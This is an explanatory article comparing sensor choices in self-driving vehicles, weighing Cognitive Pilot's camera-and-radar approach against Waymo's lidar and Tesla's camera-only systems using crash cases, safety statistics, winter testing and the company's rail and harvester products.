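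Accounts differ on whether Tretyakov was using Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed. When asked, he said he was in a drive assistance mode in which he still held the wheel. Engadget's *Tesla in Moscow crashes into tow truck while on Autopilot* (2019) reported that Autopilot was active and that Tesla declined to comment. InsideEVs' *Tesla Model 3 Hits Truck And Explodes* found one Russian outlet reporting that Autopilot was on and another describing only driver assistance with his hands on the wheel. These accounts may be compatible, because Autopilot was a Level 2 system, which a human had to supervise throughout, and Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. But his description would also fit a simpler assistance function.

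InsideEVs noted that the car in the video clearly brakes before the impact, but could not tell whether the driver or the car applied the brakes. If the car did, its sensors detected the truck, but too late. To stop in time from 100 km/h on a dry road, the car would have needed at least about 50 metres, a distance it would cover in 1.8 seconds at that speed.

A Model 3 of that year had eight cameras, a forward-facing radar and short-range ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. That is close to the combination Uskova recommends, but the radar was an ordinary one, not the 4D imaging radar she was selling. Ordinary car radar is poor at picking out stationary objects, and the fence made the truck even harder to pick out because their echoes could merge. Uskova could therefore argue that the car needed better radar, while a lidar supporter could say it needed lidar. Nobody appears to have published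 a test of either idea on this crash.

The commentary *Tesla Autopilot alleged failure makes you wonder about how they train it* blames the driver, but asks why the car missed a kind of obstacle that Teslas had hit before. In January 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot had hit a fire truck parked on a freeway near Los Angeles. Levin and Beene (2019) reported that the NTSB blamed that crash partly on the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, and partly on Tesla's design. The NTSB criticized the design for letting the driver stop paying attention, which is a different fault from lacking a particular sensor.

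No comparable official report on the Moscow crash seems to be public. Tesla's data could show whether Autopilot was on and who braked. Without that data, the explanation depends largely on the driver's account, and he says he never saw the truck.

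## Which sensors do self-driving companies use, including her own?

Waymo, Yandex, the Russian developer Navio and the Chinese robotaxi operator Apollo Go all combine cameras and radar with lidar. Tesla uses only cameras. None of the five uses Uskova's combination of cameras and radar without lidar, although Waymo now uses imaging radar of the general kind she promoted. Her own company's systems are used mainly in rail transport and farming, and there is no sign that it ever launched a driverless car service.

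### Sensors and scale

| Company | Sensors | Human supervision | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cameras, lidar, imaging radar | Nobody in the car; remote staff help | 3.9 million driverless miles a week on average, April to June 2026 |
| Tesla Robotaxi | Cameras | Nobody in the driverless cars; remote operators sometimes drive | 558,000 driverless miles in its best week, as of October 2026 |
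| Apollo Go (Baidu) | Cameras, lidar, radar, ultrasonic | Nobody in the driverless cars; remote staff help | 3.1 million driverless rides, July to September 2025 |
| Yandex | Cameras, lidar, radar | Unclear for the current service | More than 1,000 rides in two Moscow districts by November 2026 |
| Navio | Cameras, lidar, radar | Engineer in the truck's cab, as of 2025 | No driverless service known |

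The American mileage figures come from Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026) and cover different periods. Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so the table compares Tesla's best week with Waymo's mileage from the spring. Waymo has since opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

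Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California between July and September had no rider aboard. Waymo still completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September alone.

Tesla is much smaller but growing fast. In July 2026 it reported a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles, fewer than it now drives in a week. In December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether that total includes miles with a human supervisor.

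Baidu's RT6 robotaxi carries 38 sensors, eight of them lidars. Navio, which has concentrated on motorway trucks, also uses lidar. This is awkward for Uskova because Navio began as SberAutoTech, a subsidiary of her own investor, Sberbank.

### Waymo's case for using all three

In August 2025, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, called lidar and radar "an additional safety net" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*). He showed videos in which lidar detected people about to step into the road sooner than the cameras did. Waymo chose the videos, and they don't show whether a good imaging radar would have detected the same people.

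According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras, radar and lidar complement each other, with radar compensating for cameras in heavy rain, fog or dust. Uskova says something similar about radar, but she and Waymo disagree about whether it can also supply the detailed shapes that Waymo gets from lidar.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, went further in a summer 2026 talk, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short*. He accepted that cameras are reasonable for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching a human driver. But he said that for a car that has to be much safer than a human, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

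A hypothetical example shows how that could happen. Suppose that in one dangerous situation in 1,000, the camera's picture lacks the information needed to avoid a crash, and that the software at first mishandles one in ten of the rest. That makes about 101 failures per 1,000 situations. Better training that cuts software errors to one in 100 brings the total down to about 11, and one in 1,000 brings it down to about 2. Even perfect software would still leave 1. The large early gains are almost no help in predicting this minimum. Another sensor lowers it if it detects the hazards the camera misses.

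Thirumalai made the same point to Axios in August 2026, saying that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) also reports that Waymo found visibility far better with all three sensors than with one or more removed. That is Waymo's own finding, but in the independent K-Radar tests, adding lidar also improved a system that had a camera and a radar.

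The weak point in Dolgov's argument is that a car can slow down or stop when its view is poor, as a sensible human would. Relying on cameras alone might therefore limit how often and how fast a service can drive, rather than how safe it is, though that would still be a serious limit for a taxi company.

One of Dolgov's examples counts directly against Uskova, whose company listed dust among lidar's weaknesses in its launch publicity. He said that in a Phoenix dust storm, the camera showed almost nothing while lidar clearly picked out a pedestrian at the roadside. But Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, describes a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles in which dust from the leading vehicle obscured both camera and lidar, while radar could still register metal obstacles. Both accounts can be true, since lidar loses more of its signal in thicker dust.

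### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla made its fullest case against lidar at an event in April 2019. Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and said the sensors were expensive and unnecessary. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, argued that people drive with their eyes and that roads are built for vision, since signs and traffic lights convey information visually. He thought lidar gave developers "a false sense of progress" because it let them put off the harder problem of interpreting camera images.

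The case for cameras was also commercial. Miller estimates that a Waymo car of 2019 might have carried over $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car. Tesla could therefore afford to put cameras on every car it sold and collect video from all of them. By then it had over a billion miles of data from cars with Autopilot, compared with roughly 10 million for Waymo. More data would improve the software, which would sell more cars.

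At that time Teslas still had radar. In May 2021 Tesla announced that it would remove radar from Model 3 and Model Y cars built in the United States, and that July it released driving software that used only cameras. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Karpathy said the new system significantly outperformed the old one after training on more than 1.5 petabytes of video. Tesla had supplemented that video with radar data, so radar helped train the camera-only system. Tesla dropped its ultrasonic sensors in 2022.

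In August 2025, Musk also argued on X that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because when they disagree with the cameras, the car has to choose which sensors to rely on. He said this was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Waymo's cars now do so, although Hubbard reports that the company halted freeway driving for more than two months in 2026 before resuming at the end of July.

Musk is right that combining sensors crudely can make things worse. If a camera misses 2% of obstacles and a radar independently misses 5%, a car that brakes only when both report something will miss 6.9%, over three times as many as with the camera alone. A car that brakes when either reports something will miss only 0.1%, but it will also brake for both sensors' false alarms.

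Developers can avoid that choice by having the software weigh the sensors' data before it identifies what is there. Dolgov says Waymo processes each sensor's data separately and then merges them into a single view of the world. Uskova's Low Level Data Fusion combines the sensors' measurements before recognition. It only works if the software learns when to discount a sensor's data. Otherwise, one sensor can make detection worse, as an obscured camera did for a lidar-and-radar detector in the K-Radar test.

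Uskova shares Musk's view that lidar costs too much, and her company, like Tesla, has tried to do without detailed maps. She disagrees with Tesla about radar, and her case is stronger on two points. First, Tesla removed ordinary radar, which she also considered inadequate, so its removal is weak evidence about 4D imaging radar. Second, radar measures distance directly. Leaf Jiang, who runs a company that makes camera-based 3D vision, told IEEE Spectrum that an adult at 50 metres and a child at 25 metres can look the same size in a picture. A radar echo takes twice as long to return from the adult.

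The conditions that worry American regulators also support her case for using radar with cameras. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Miller lists the conditions as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Cognitive Pilot's standard example of why a camera needs radar is low sun.

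### What the crash records show

Waymo has driven enough miles for its safety record to be meaningful. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo did the analysis itself, and its comparison leaves out freeways, but it uses crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and publishes the list so that others can check.

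Tesla's record is shorter and disputed. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news summary, says Tesla's first robotaxi safety report claimed no injuries or airbag deployments in 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) up to 18 October. Tesla estimated that human drivers would cause nine injury crashes over that distance.

In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, however, the pseudonymous Tesla critic Motorhead (2026) counted 24 driverless Tesla crashes in NHTSA's data up to September, one of which put someone in hospital. Both can be right only if Tesla leaves out some crashes, such as those in which a remote operator was driving. Motorhead found three of these since the cars went driverless. In July, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported Tesla's earlier claim, which depends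 on what Tesla considers notable.

Even by the critic's count, Tesla's injury record so far doesn't look worse than Waymo's. Tesla had one injury crash in nearly 2 million miles, or about 0.5 per million. At Waymo's rate, it would have had one or two. Tesla's record on minor crashes looks worse. It had 24 over the same distance, or about 12 per million miles, while Waymo reported 6.0 per million in California between July and September, under a rule that counts any contact. This comparison is rough because the cities and reporting rules differ.

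Neither comparison tests Dolgov's claim, which is about reaching very low rates of serious harm. Human drivers would be expected to cause less than one serious-injury crash in 3.1 million miles. Tesla would need to drive about 270 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it matches Waymo's rate. Driving that far would take nine years at the pace of its best week, although the service is growing quickly.

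If a clear difference emerges, that alone won't show that lidar caused it. Waymo also uses detailed maps, which Musk rejects, and a separate safety system that checks each planned path before the car follows it. The companies differ in their software, service areas and use of remote staff too. Thirumalai told Mathews that nobody can compare Waymo statistically with another system, because comparable safety measures don't exist. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, also used lidar and radar, and it failed to recover after a serious accident in San Francisco. In the earlier Tempe crash, the car detected a pedestrian with lidar and still hit her.

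A better test would be to run the same software on the same roads with one sensor removed. Waymo says it has made such comparisons while training its models, but outsiders would need to see the detailed results to judge how much lidar adds to a system with good imaging radar.

### Lidar users in the snow

Uskova's claim about harsh roads had an early test in Moscow, her own city. In February 2018, Yandex released a video of its lidar-equipped self-driving car on the city's streets after heavy snow, with an engineer at the wheel in case of trouble. The video shows that snow on the ground did not make a lidar car useless, but it is a single video chosen by the company and does not show how often the engineer had to take over on other days. Yandex has kept lidar since.

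Uskova's objection to lidar applies to days when snow is falling. In MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis*, Raj Rajamani, an autonomous vehicle expert at the University of Minnesota, said that lidar helps when snow hides the lane markings, because the car can match the shapes around it to a stored map. But he said it works less well while snow is falling, and he expected Waymo to suspend service beyond some threshold.

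Waymo's 271.3 million miles provide little evidence about driving in snow, because they all come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, where snow is rare or absent. Uskova's old jibe about Google's sunny Californian roads still applies to most of the data.

Waymo prepared for snow in the winter of 2025–26. It was testing in Minneapolis with a driver behind the wheel, and said it had also tested in the Sierra Nevada and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) said the new hardware in its sixth-generation system would let it expand into places with extreme winter weather. The changes include cleaning systems for the cameras, lidar that penetrates weather better and new radar software for rain and snow. Waymo is therefore improving radar for the conditions Uskova talks about, while keeping lidar.

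Those are a manufacturer's claims about a new product, much like hers in 2018. The current winter, the first since Waymo opened to the public in Denver, should produce better evidence. The most useful figures would be how many hours of service Waymo cancels because of snow and how often its cars need remote help on snowy days.

### What became of her forecasts

Uskova's companies planned a Level 4 car by the end of 2019, but no such car appears to have reached customers or carried the public without a human supervisor. There is also no public sign that the company produced 4 to 4.5 million radars a year by 2022. That would have been enough for about one in twenty new vehicles worldwide, less than four years after the company announced its first prototype.

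The pre-order for 200,000 radars is harder to check, because Uskova never named the carmaker. At her price of $130 each, it would have been worth $26 million. No carmaker seems to have confirmed it.

These failures do not show that the radar was bad. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led most foreign carmakers to leave Russia and probably ended any chance of large export orders. But the Level 4 deadline had passed more than two years earlier. Love's 2019 profile and the other launch coverage described the radar as close to mass production, and the public record does not support that.

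### Trams, trains and harvesters

The company has had more success away from cars. Its Cognitive Track Detector is in regular use on trams in St Petersburg, a company representative told CNews for *ИИ-системы «Когнитив Пилот» повышают безопасность рельсового транспорта* (2026). The detector identifies which track the tram will follow. This matters at junctions, where a person standing beside one track may be in the path of a tram taking another. The detector is one component of a driving system, and its use does not mean the trams are driverless.

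Uskova described a system of cameras and radars, without lidar, for the Moscow tram. Cognitive Pilot also makes a system for locomotives, but it is unclear which sensors the trains now in service use. The company's harvester system relied on a single camera, while foreign rivals used laser scanners.

A harvester is a good place to save money on sensors. The edge between standing and cut crop is usually easy to see, and the machine moves slowly. At 7 km/h, with one second to react and gentle braking, it stops in under 3 metres, while a car at 50 km/h on a wet road needs about 34 metres. It also rarely meets cyclists or oncoming traffic, and an operator normally sits in the cab and can take over or wait if dust hides the crop edge. The harvester's single camera shows that lidar is unnecessary for that job, but it doesn't support Uskova's case for radar, because the harvester didn't use radar.

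Trams are a harder test because they share streets with cars and pedestrians, and St Petersburg has harsh winters. They also take longer to stop than cars, because steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. At 40 km/h, with ordinary braking of 1.2 metres per second squared and one second to react, a tram needs about 63 metres to stop, so radar's range is useful.

But a tram cannot swerve, so its software never has to choose a path around a parked van or judge a gap in oncoming traffic. It mainly has to decide whether something is on the track ahead, or about to be. A car in a city must decide this for every path it might take. If a driver is also watching, a low accident count may be due to the driver's attention as much as the sensors. Cognitive Pilot could strengthen its case by publishing how often drivers had to brake for something the system missed, with separate figures for snow.
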